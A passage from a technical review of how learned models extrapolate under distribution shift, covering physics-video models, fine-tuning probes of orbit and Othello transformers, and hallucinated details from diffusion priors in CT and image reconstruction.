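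Two variants help locate the cause. The average gap grew from 0.013 to 0.168 when the network predicted the next position directly, without the chain of additions. When the network kept the additions but worked on the output of the baseline's fixed VAE, the gap was 0.090, compared with 0.300 for the diffusion model. A model with a fixed VAE can therefore extrapolate much better than the diffusion model did, though a simpler description of the scene improves extrapolation further.

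The size of the advantage is uncertain. Li, Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once and trained the diffusion model for 10,000 to 20,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the original study. When one model had to learn all five tasks, the diffusion model's gap was about 28 times as large as the new model's at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, but only about 5 times as large at 128 × 128. The new model also draws each frame by warping the last input frame, so it copies the object's appearance instead of generating it. This largely explains why it could move a blue square from right to left after training only on red balls that moved from left to right. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not handle richer scenes or changes in appearance, such as a shifting color.

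*Render, Don't Decode* (Nzoyem and Comi, 2026) trains another model with an unusual design on the original 30,000 collision videos. The model represents each frame as the weights of a small network that draws that frame. The paper shows examples of the model following balls with unfamiliar sizes and speeds. Such examples are weaker evidence than an average error over a full test set.

### Evidence from pretrained generators

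Built-in motion may not be necessary. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six pretrained video generators to scenes in which an earthquake shakes a ceiling with a hanging lamp. They trained a small set of added weights on 5,206 simulated videos, using the usual generative loss with no term that rewards correct physics. Before this training, none of the generators produced a normal swing.

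Afterwards, the best of them, Wan, had an average error in horizontal position of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel, across 400 new cases. These included new earthquakes, new objects, and rods somewhat shorter or longer than those in training. The researchers also halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, which never happened in the training examples. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 such tests, and the weakest model did so in 27.

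A subtler test used the fact that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. For a pendulum released at angle θ₀, measured in radians, the period is approximately

T = T_n (1 + θ₀²/16)

where T_n is the period of a very small swing. A release at 60° should take 7.1% longer per swing than one at 10°. This effect contributed little to the training videos, because most swings in them were small. Yet five of the six generators reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a true swing.

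Given a single frame, only Wan made the lamp swing, in three of four runs. Another generator, Hunyuan, left the lamp hanging motionless at 60°, but produced a correct swing when given two seconds of motion to continue. Hunyuan could therefore continue the motion, but it inferred the state of the scene incorrectly from a single frame.

These findings limit the conclusion of the ball experiments but do not overturn it. The six generators had seen large amounts of other video, possibly including pendulums. Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training from scratch. But the lamp results suggest another explanation for why the slow balls speed up. The model may handle constant motion well but misjudge an unfamiliar speed from three frames. If so, giving it the initial state as numbers should have helped, but in the collision task it did not. However, those numbers were also outside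 the training range, so the model may have misread them too.

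## Fine-tuning as a test of what orbit and board-game models learned

The simulated-ball experiments judged models by the motion they generated, but several methods can produce accurate motion, and only some of them help with a new question about the same system. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's path from the shape of its elliptical orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipse and also gave the force on the planet at every point. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's mechanics. They fine-tuned it on a few examples of a new task and examined how it extrapolated to the rest.

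### The inductive bias probe

The method needs a system with a known state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. For example, a counter starts on square 1 of a two-square line, and each move sends it right (R), sends it left (L) or leaves it in place (S). The sequences R and SR both end on square 2, while RL ends on square 1. Suppose a network has learned to predict legal moves in such sequences.

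The experimenter randomly labels each square 0 or 1 and gives each sequence the label of its final square. They then fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences and record its predictions for new ones. They repeat this many times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels.

If the network extrapolates based on the state, it should give R and SR the same answer in every round, because both end on square 2. Vafa and colleagues call this respecting state. The network should also give R and RL different answers in rounds where their final squares have different labels, which they call distinguishing state. A network that always answered 0 would respect state but never distinguish it. A network that based its answers on the number of moves could give R and SR different answers, and so fail to respect state.

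Before rescaling, the two scores are

respecting = P(m(x) = m(x′) | s(x) = s(x′))
distinguishing = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | s(x) ≠ s(x′))

Here m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer to sequence x, s(x) is the state that x leads to, and the probabilities are taken over pairs of sequences and rounds of labels. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 matches an uninformative model. The scores don't depend on whether any single answer is correct, because a few examples are consistent with many labellings.

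### Force predictions from an orbit model

For the orbit experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 times the Earth–Sun distance, into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

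The state of a planet and its sun consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a different linear function of this state. Because the outputs are continuous, the researchers measured how far apart predictions were instead of counting matches. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

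They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With true forces for 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the remaining forces poorly. For comparison, a simple method looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states, and it predicted the forces well.

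In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the transformer's predictions in each of five samples, which they call galaxies. The search returned cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one, sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another, and a different nonsensical formula for each of the rest. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of the method that used the true state.

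Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned model. The formulas may differ only because no short formula fits those predictions, so the search returns whichever one best fits each draw. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r. The result is good evidence that the model did not extrapolate by Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used several other laws.

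The comparison also favours the method with the true state because it receives the masses. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its own mass, so the transformer's input reveals little about m₂. To reduce this problem, the researchers scaled the forces in the solar-system test so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. Its predictions still led to the wrong formula, m₁/eʳ, so missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure.

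A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models from 2025. Each received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor.

None of these errors is fallback in the strict sense, because the original training contained no forces for the predictions to move toward. The experiment instead tests whether near-perfect prediction on familiar data is evidence that a model has inferred structure it can use on a new task, and for Newton's law it was not.

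### Scores on a line of squares and on Othello

The lattice experiment placed the counter from the earlier example on lines of two to five squares. In the board game Othello, two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opposing tiles it traps. The networks were trained on 20 million games to predict the next move from only the list of squares played. After pretraining, the transformer's top prediction was legal every time on the five-square line and 99.9% of the time in Othello.

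Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with several networks that read one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, including the older LSTM and the newer Mamba-2. They also fine-tuned untrained copies of each network as baselines.

| Network | Pretrained | Five squares: respecting | Five squares: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
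| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as the number of squares grew. In Othello, pretraining made the transformer no better at respecting state and clearly worse at distinguishing it. The untrained transformer's high score for respecting state does not necessarily mean it worked out the board. Two games that reach the same board must contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that mostly ignored order would also score well.

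Pretraining looks much more useful on tasks with a simple relation to the board. Transformers fine-tuned to predict which player had more tiles were 75.4% accurate without pretraining and 95.6% accurate with it. Accuracy at predicting which half of the board held more black tiles rose from 85.5% to 96.5%. The pretrained transformer had evidently learned something about the board that helped on both tasks.

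The labels probably explain the difference. In the probe, two boards that differ by one tile receive unrelated labels, whereas the answer to who has more tiles is usually the same for both. A network that encoded the whole board but was biased toward smooth functions would tend to give similar boards the same answer, which would lower its distinguishing score. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's distinguishing score in Othello rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its respecting score fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

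### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the boards that the networks failed to distinguish. Many different Othello boards allow the same next moves. On the five-square line, squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, while each end square rules one out. The researchers therefore split the distinguishing score into pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the pretrained transformer in Othello, the score was 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others. In both games, all five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves.

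In another test, the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the full board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to play legally, and their mistakes were mostly ones that didn't affect which next moves were legal.

Boards with the same legal moves may also tend to look more alike, and squares 2, 3 and 4 are closer together on average than other pairs of squares on the line. These similarities could explain part of the gap in scores. The drawing test is less open to this objection, although a board with only a few errors would often keep the same legal moves by chance.

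The grouping makes sense under next-token training. If two boards allow the same moves and the games are random, the best prediction is the same for both, so telling them apart doesn't reduce the error on the next move. The difference may matter several moves later, but a transformer can then reread the whole game and work out what it needs. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that such training therefore gives a transformer no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state. A network with a fixed-size memory can't reread earlier moves, which may be why the transformer scored worst on the lattice.

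Some training signal does reach the other squares, however. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced how a transformer trained on random Othello games learned each square. They split the signal into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the error on the next move.
- Pre-caching comes from errors on later moves, because the transformer can look back at what it computed earlier.
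- Circuit sharing arises because the same weights process every move, so a network that learns to track a corner for move 40 will also tend to track it at move 10.

The direct part had a positive influence on squares that affected the next legal moves (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4), but no detectable effect on the other squares (−4.7 to 2.7). Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive effects on those other squares, and the network learned them too, but less reliably. The network therefore groups by legal moves only to a degree.

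### From failed extrapolation to missing knowledge

Rofin and colleagues used linear probes to measure what the network had learned. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted separately, that predicts some fact from a network's internal activations. Unlike the inductive bias probe, it doesn't require fine-tuning the network. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to find board states in Othello networks, and *MetaOthello* (2026) notes similar findings for chess. The paper also reports that researchers have converged on defining a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the state. By that definition, a network can have a world model and still do badly on the inductive bias probe.

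Vafa and colleagues object that many different descriptions of a game may be readable from the same activations, so a linear probe can't determine which one the network uses. Results can also depend on whether the probe looks for black and white tiles or for the current player's and the opponent's. A readable state also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) supplied the exact state of a simulated pole balanced on a cart and added noise only to the predictions of how that state would change. The state remained perfectly readable, but the predictions and the resulting control of the cart got worse.

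Fine-tuning has its own weakness, because it may fail to use knowledge the network has. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The transformer received only code numbers for the cities, yet a map of the world appeared in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the transformer on 100,000 examples of one kind of question that included the new cities.

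After fine-tuning on angles, the transformer could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. Park also fine-tuned on pairs of tasks and used a linear probe fitted to the old cities to locate the new ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was one of the two tasks. A transformer that had the new cities in its original training placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

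Fine-tuning therefore may not use a model's internal map, even a complete one, and whether it does can depend on the task. The orbit transformer might likewise have encoded positions and speeds that it didn't use in the force task. Park's models were small, so this remains only a possible explanation. Even if it is correct, knowledge that goes unused after fine-tuning doesn't improve the model's answers to a new problem.

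### Changing how the orbit model learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit failure partly to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, and the probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86.

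In smaller experiments on sine waves, they measured how this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the left side by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. A poor map makes distance, and therefore force, harder to calculate. But the released transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it presumably had better location information in some form this linear probe missed.

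Liu and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the network more robust to its own small errors. They also cut the number of past positions it could see from 100 to two. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

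Linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from a network that saw two positions, compared with about 0.9 from one that saw 100. The network that saw 100 positions had instead learned the geometry of the ellipse. Probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation from it with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 from the network that saw two.

The Newtonian result partly follows from the design. When the network sees only two positions, the acceleration is the main thing left for it to calculate. All the simulated suns also had the same mass, so the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test. Their experiment shows that a transformer can compute something close to the force when its training set-up leads it there, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task.

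The network that was given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favour the Newtonian one. Fitting an ellipse is also structural inference, since it works for ellipses that were not in the training data. It would fail if a second star pulled the planet off its ellipse, whereas a calculation based on forces could include the extra pull.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and still obtained better forces. Their transformer was about the same size as the original but trained on only 100,000 two-body systems. One version predicted how a planet moved relative to its star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of each body would change over time.

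The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored its predictions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. Across eight planets and two time intervals, the average score rose from 0.337 for the plain transformer to 0.544. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores were 0.271 and 0.413, respectively.

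These gains come from a single pretraining run. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, so the predicted directions were still far from Newton's. The researchers did not test whether the size of the force grew correctly with mass. A different version, which calculated each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the other body, had less than half the position error in ordinary orbit forecasts but predicted force directions less accurately.

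## Image reconstruction under mild and severe shift

The orbit transformer had to learn physics from examples, but in image reconstruction researchers usually know the physics that produced the measurements, so a program can check every output against them. A computed tomography (CT) scanner, for example, sends X-rays through an object from many angles and records how much each ray weakens. For any candidate image, the program can calculate what the scanner would have recorded and compare that with the real measurements. This check limits the errors a wrong training prior can cause, but images with false details can still pass it.

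### Alternating between prior and measurements

A diffusion model used for reconstruction can be an ordinary image generator, trained without any scanner data. A separate program, called a solver, combines the model with the measurements. The solver starts from pure noise and alternates between two steps. In one, the network denoises the image using the prior it learned in training. In the other, the solver adjusts the image to better match the measurements.

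Denker and colleagues set out how several solvers do this. In one of them, DiffPIR, the network predicts a clean image p from the current noisy one, and the solver finds the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + ρ‖x − p‖²

Here A turns an image into measurements, y is the real measurements, and ρ sets the weight of the network's prediction. The solver then adds some noise back, so the image again resembles the noisy images from training, and repeats the process at a slightly lower noise level.

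Suppose x is just the height of a chair's seat, the network predicts 0, and the measurement is 5. The best x is (5 + 0 × ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 4 when ρ = 0.25 and 1 when ρ = 4. If the measurements contain no information about the backrest, the backrest affects only the second term, so its best value is the network's prediction for any ρ. At the next step the network can change the backrest to suit the corrected seat, but only using the relationship between the two that it learned in training.

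Another popular solver, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), follows each ordinary denoising step with one small step in the direction that reduces the mismatch with the measurements fastest, instead of solving a fitting problem. RED-diff adjusts a single image to fit the measurements and penalises images that the network denoises badly. PnP-Flow works much like DiffPIR but uses a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model.

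Jin and colleagues point out that in solvers such as DPS, false content can enter at the denoising step, before the solver makes any correction. The correction then removes only what the measurements contradict.

### False details that fit the measurements

A scanner that measures only the total brightness of each row and column cannot distinguish between some images. In a two-by-two image with two bright pixels, every total is 1 whether the bright pixels are at the top left and bottom right or at the top right and bottom left. A model that had only seen the first pattern could return it for an object with the second, and its output would match the measurements exactly. Measuring along the diagonal from top left to bottom right would distinguish the two patterns, because the total is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

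In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) deliberately created errors of this kind in brain scans. They took 1,450 sharp MRI slices and simulated the blurred, low-resolution images of a weaker scanner. They altered DPS so that its output moved away from the true image inside small patches while still fitting the measurements. For comparison, they made patches that contradicted the measurements.

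| Reconstruction | Mismatch with measurements | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPS | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False patches that contradict the measurements | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False patches that fit the measurements | 0.003 | 0.041 |

A consistency check could catch the patches in the second row. The patches in the last row fit the measurements better than the ordinary reconstruction did, although their error was almost twice as large. The researchers produced these errors deliberately, so the numbers don't show how often solvers make them on their own.

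### Walnut scans with the wrong training data

Denker and colleagues tested how much the training images matter by reconstructing slices of walnuts from simulated CT scans. They chose walnuts because the set-up let them control exactly how much information each scan contained, and they varied the number of angles from 8 to 128.

They compared the generative solvers with simpler methods, which all minimise

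½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The regularizer R penalizes implausible images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In total variation, R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours flat areas with sharp edges. It needs no training. The other two methods, WCRR and LSR, learn R from images. WCRR has about 10,000 parameters and LSR about 4 million, compared with about 80 million for the diffusion models. The researchers tuned every method's settings on validation images.

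The models were first trained on images of walnuts, then retrained on human CT scans, synthetic pictures of ellipses or photographs of celebrity faces. A 3-decibel drop in peak signal-to-noise ratio means the squared error roughly doubles. With 32 angles, the ratios in decibels were as follows.

| Method | Trained on walnuts | Human CT | Ellipses | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCRR | 29.07 | 28.27 | 27.44 | 26.47 |
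| LSR | 31.86 | 26.61 | 25.17 | 29.37 |
| DiffPIR | 30.90 | 21.44 | 24.70 | 27.57 |
| PnP-Flow | 31.24 | 22.38 | 24.08 | 24.09 |

DiffPIR and PnP-Flow both beat WCRR when trained on walnuts, but fell about 6 decibels behind it when trained on human CT. WCRR lost at most 2.6 decibels whenever its training data changed.

With 128 angles, the measurements nearly determine the image, so a wrong prior should matter less. For this case, the next table also gives the data mismatch in brackets. This is the squared difference between the reconstruction's predicted measurements and the real ones, divided by the average value of that difference for the true image. A value near or below 1 means the reconstruction fits the scan about as well as the true image does, or better.

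| Method | Trained on human CT | Ellipses | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (no training) | 28.5 (0.90) | 28.5 (0.90) | 28.5 (0.90) |
| WCRR | 29.66 (0.94) | 29.04 (0.95) | 29.01 (0.92) |
| LSR | 29.48 (0.94) | 26.53 (0.90) | 30.16 (0.95) |
| DiffPIR | 24.85 (0.89) | 27.11 (0.87) | 29.20 (0.97) |
| PnP-Flow | 25.51 (0.93) | 26.33 (0.89) | 26.65 (0.80) |
| RED-diff | 25.08 (0.80) | 26.07 (0.77) | 27.93 (0.86) |
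| DPS | 21.63 (4.91) | 25.50 (1.27) | 24.58 (1.33) |

Only WCRR beat total variation with all three training sets. DiffPIR beat it once, and the other generative solvers never did. In most cases, a reconstruction's fit to the scan did not reveal the error. When trained on human CT, DiffPIR had more than twice the squared error of total variation, but both fitted the scan equally well. Even with 128 angles, a scan records some details only weakly, and noise can hide the difference between correct and incorrect versions of them.

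The errors also took on features of the training data. LSR and the generative models trained on ellipses produced flat patches in the walnut, while those trained on faces smoothed it. Increasing the weight of the prior in models trained on ellipses made the generative reconstructions look like ellipses, although DiffPIR's kept some of the walnut's structure. Because the errors varied with the training set, they are good evidence of fallback and not just of poor image quality.

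The results are harder to rank by shift severity. Human CT scans were the worst training data for the generative solvers at 128 angles, even though they come from the same kind of machine as the walnut scans and so might seem the mildest shift. Photographs of faces were usually the best. Denker and colleagues suggest that rich training sets help, at least for LSR, and the variety of textures in a training set may matter more than its subject.

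They also suspect that large models generalize worse because they can reproduce their training distribution more exactly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in architecture, training and solver. LSR has about 400 times as many parameters as WCRR and still did better when both were trained on faces. Stable Diffusion 3.0, a much larger image generator, reached 27.78 decibels with 128 angles, below total variation but well above DiffPIR trained on human CT. Stable Diffusion's score is hard to interpret because the model works on compressed images, which makes it harder for a solver to match the measurements.

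A detailed prior still helps when it suits the object. In another test, the researchers shifted each scan angle by up to 0.7 degrees but gave the solvers the original angles. With 32 angles, PnP-Flow trained on walnuts scored highest at 28.96 decibels, just ahead of LSR at 28.62.

### From celebrity faces to other faces and animals

Denker and colleagues also kept the training data the same and tested on images that differed from it by increasing amounts. They trained WCRR, LSR and the generative models on celebrity faces, then tested them on new celebrity faces, faces from another collection (a medium shift) and animals (a severe shift). They also included PnP-LSR, a version of LSR trained on general photographs.

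In the table, deblurring means removing a known blur, and enlargement means recovering a picture from a copy that is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high. The numbers are again in decibels.

| Method | Deblurring: celebrities | Other faces | Animals | Enlargement: celebrities | Other faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PnP-LSR | 31.43 | 29.88 | 27.80 | 25.99 | 24.63 | 23.92 |
| WCRR | 30.60 | 28.89 | 27.46 | 25.29 | 24.08 | 23.48 |
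| DiffPIR | 30.57 | 28.18 | 26.04 | 26.86 | 24.21 | 22.86 |
| DPS | 30.28 | 27.94 | 25.74 | 25.84 | 23.49 | 21.97 |
| PnP-Flow | 32.00 | 29.70 | 27.72 | 27.01 | 25.28 | 23.92 |

Every method did worse on animals than on celebrities, but not all of that drop comes from distribution shift. PnP-LSR had no special training on celebrities, yet its deblurring score was 3.6 decibels lower on animals. The animal pictures are probably harder to restore, perhaps because fur has a lot of fine detail.

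Subtracting PnP-LSR's losses from those of the other solvers gives a rough estimate of the effect of shift. In deblurring, DiffPIR lost 0.8 decibels more than PnP-LSR on other faces and 0.9 more on animals, so the loss was hardly any greater under the more severe shift. In enlargement, where the input contains much less information, the difference grew from 1.3 to 1.9 decibels. DPS and PnP-Flow showed the same contrast between the tasks. The severity of the shift therefore mattered most where the solver depended heavily on its prior.

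The generative solvers still had better LPIPS scores, even on animals. LPIPS measures the visual similarity of two images by comparing features that a classification network extracts from them, and lower values are better. In enlargement, DiffPIR scored 0.106 on celebrities and WCRR scored 0.486. The gap was smaller on animals, where they scored 0.460 and 0.674.

The failure was most visible when the researchers removed a large block from each picture. DPS and DiffPIR filled the hole in celebrity faces with a believable part of a face, but DiffPIR filled the hole in a picture of a cat with a human face. The rest of the picture makes a cat's face a far more sensible guess, but a check against the measurements can't rule out the human face because no pixel inside the block was measured. WCRR and LSR filled the same hole with a smooth, unrealistic patch.

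### Why blur is easier to notice

A cat reconstructed with a human face is obviously wrong, but an invented structure in a scientific or medical image is more dangerous because it can resemble a real one. With only 8 or 16 angles, the generative solvers produced sharp internal structures that the walnut didn't have, even after training on walnuts. The regularizers blurred those regions. A viewer can see that a blurred region lacks information and order another scan, but has no reason to doubt a sharp false structure. Blur can also hide a real tumour, so it is safer only if the viewer treats the blurred region as unknown.

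Kim and colleagues found that experts have trouble identifying such errors. When two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, two experts tried to tell HalluGen's false images from ordinary DPS reconstructions and were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Common quality scores can have the same weakness. In examples from industrial inspection and brain tumour scans, peak signal-to-noise ratio, LPIPS and a third standard measure all rated hallucinated images above slightly blurred but correct ones. Kim and colleagues developed a score that gives more weight to local differences in image features, and it detected hallucinations better. This score requires the true image, which a hospital doesn't have, so they also trained detectors that work without it.

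### Conflicting results on mismatched priors

Other benchmarks also give reasons for caution about diffusion models. According to Denker and colleagues, *InverseBench* (2025), a benchmark for problems in the physical sciences, found that these models were strongly biased toward their training data and often missed unexpected features. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compares diffusion models with established methods for CT on data that include new scans from a synchrotron, a very intense X-ray source. Denker and colleagues report that total variation, one of the established methods, was often highly competitive in this comparison when the measurements were informative.

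Jia and colleagues are more optimistic. Their model trained on bedroom images restored faces almost as well as a model trained on faces when the missing pixels were scattered. They also cite earlier work in which a diffusion model trained only on brain MRI reconstructed knee and abdomen scans. They recommend a mismatched prior as a reasonable default when no matched prior is available, but only if the measurements are informative.

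Séguy and Rodet (2026), in *FB-GDM*, reported further success with a new solver. Like DiffPIR, it balances the network's prediction p against the measurements y. For a single number that the instrument measures directly, the balance is

x = (γ_b y + γ_r p) / (γ_b + γ_r)

where γ_b and γ_r are the precisions, or inverse variances, of the two sources. Most solvers use fixed settings here, which a user has to tune. FB-GDM estimates both precisions anew at every denoising step, using only the measurements and the known operator A. It alternates between updating the image and checking how far the image lies from each source. If the network's prediction is far from any image that fits the measurements, γ_r falls and the prediction loses influence.

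In one test, a model trained on celebrity faces was used to restore 30 varied photographs with a strong blur. DPS added facial features to a picture of a cat and turned parts of a cabin into face-like patterns. FB-GDM kept the main structures of the pictures and added no faces. This comparison relies on example images, so it is weaker evidence than an average score. The solver should also do little to correct the model's prediction inside a missing block, because there is no image data there to compare it with.

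The successful tests used more informative measurements, which partly explains the conflict. In the walnut experiment, DiffPIR trained on human CT scans scored 3.4 decibels higher with 128 angles than with 32. But it still scored far below total variation, so the extra angles were not enough to correct the prior it had learned from those scans.

The choice of solver matters too. When the models were trained on faces and given 128 angles, the walnut scores ranged from 24.58 decibels for DPS to 29.20 for DiffPIR. DPS is the popular solver that got no closer to the truth as the measurement noise went to zero. Even with the right training data, its score stayed near 27 decibels, while DiffPIR's rose from 34 to 41. But after training on human CT, none of the solvers came close to total variation, so choosing a better one would not have been enough either.

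Poor tuning can look much like a bad prior. Séguy and Rodet showed this on celebrity faces, which are in-distribution for their model. All the solvers in this table used the same network.

| Solver and settings | Gaussian blur | Uniform blur | Fourfold enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB-GDM, no tuning | 28.86 | 26.76 | 27.23 |
| DPS, recommended settings | 28.79 | 19.53 | 27.82 |
| ΠGDM, standard settings | 15.28 | 17.02 | 20.53 |
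| ΠGDM, tuned with the true images | 28.85 | 27.48 | 27.58 |

Tuning alone improved ΠGDM, an older solver, by more than 13 decibels on Gaussian blur. On uniform blur, DPS replaced the person's face with a different one, even though the type of image had not shifted. Some of the faces that DPS added to the cat and the cabin may therefore have come from unsuitable settings. A version of ΠGDM tuned on faces also produced faithful pictures in that test. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the walnut failures, because Denker and colleagues had tuned every solver on validation images.

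The studies also judge success differently, so both can be right. Jia and colleagues mainly ask how much a mismatched prior loses compared with a matched one, while Denker and colleagues ask whether it beats a much simpler method. On blurred animals, the face-trained DiffPIR produced recognisable results, but the simpler WCRR, trained on the same faces, scored 1.4 decibels higher.

The remaining difference may lie in the images. Bedrooms and faces are both ordinary photographs, and Jia and colleagues found that their nearby pixels are related in almost the same way. Walnut scans and human CT scans may have less in common at this scale. Testing this would require using the same priors and solvers on both kinds of image. The walnut study did not test Jia and colleagues' solver, which searches for the starting noise that leads to the best-fitting image. It did test a related solver, DMPlug,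 which fitted the scans badly even with a prior trained on walnuts.

### More cautious denoising steps

Researchers can adapt a prior to new images, but some remedies need no new training data. Jin and colleagues developed one called robust prior update, which changes only the denoising step and keeps the same rule for correcting the image toward the measurements. At the current image x, the network computes an update d. The solver moves a short distance from x in the opposite direction, computes the network's update there, and applies that update at x. The result is nearly the same as d unless small changes in the image would alter the network's update, in which case the solver takes a more conservative step.

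The method was added to DPS and tested on 1,000 face photographs for each task. Three readers compared the results with and without the method while looking at the true image, and they could call a tie.

| Task | Score without, in decibels | Score with | Readers preferred without | Readers preferred with | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing block | 19.72 | 20.40 | 10 | 102 | 888 |
| Gaussian blur | 17.71 | 17.84 | 4 | 25 | 971 |
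| Motion blur | 18.56 | 18.69 | 5 | 23 | 972 |

The method helped most with the missing block, where the prior is least constrained. Even there, the readers had no majority preference on 89% of the images. Without the true image for comparison, they were less likely to notice a difference and showed no clear preference on the two blur tasks. This again suggests that people often can't recognise an unfaithful detail from the reconstruction alone.

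On 1,000 more varied photographs per task, the gains nearly vanished. Peak signal-to-noise ratio rose by 0.15 decibels or less, visual similarity to the true image fell slightly, and the readers' preferences were consistent with chance. The method also does not flag when a particular image contains a false detail.

The method has a more basic limit under distribution shift, because it tests whether the network's proposal is stable, and a wrong proposal can be stable. If a face model would add a human face to the cat from every nearby starting point, stepping back a little would not prevent it. Jin and colleagues designed the method to reduce hallucination in general and did not measure its effect at different degrees of shift.

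### Comparing reconstructions from different measurements

Another remedy is to detect the shift without changing the reconstruction. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (Kim and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) proposes reconstructing the same object from several random subsets of the measurements. The reconstructions should agree if the object resembles the training data, because the prior should fill the gaps correctly each time. If the object is unfamiliar, the reconstructions should disagree, because the prior will fill different gaps wrongly.

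The bar stool example shows why this can work. In training, seat height and backrest height had a correlation of 0.9. If one subset of the measurements contains only the stool's seat height, 5, the model predicts a backrest height of 4.5. If another contains only its backrest height, −5, the model predicts a seat height of −4.5. For an ordinary chair with a seat height of 1 and a backrest height of 0.9, the two reconstructions are much closer, with seat heights of 1 and 0.81 and a backrest height of 0.9 in both.

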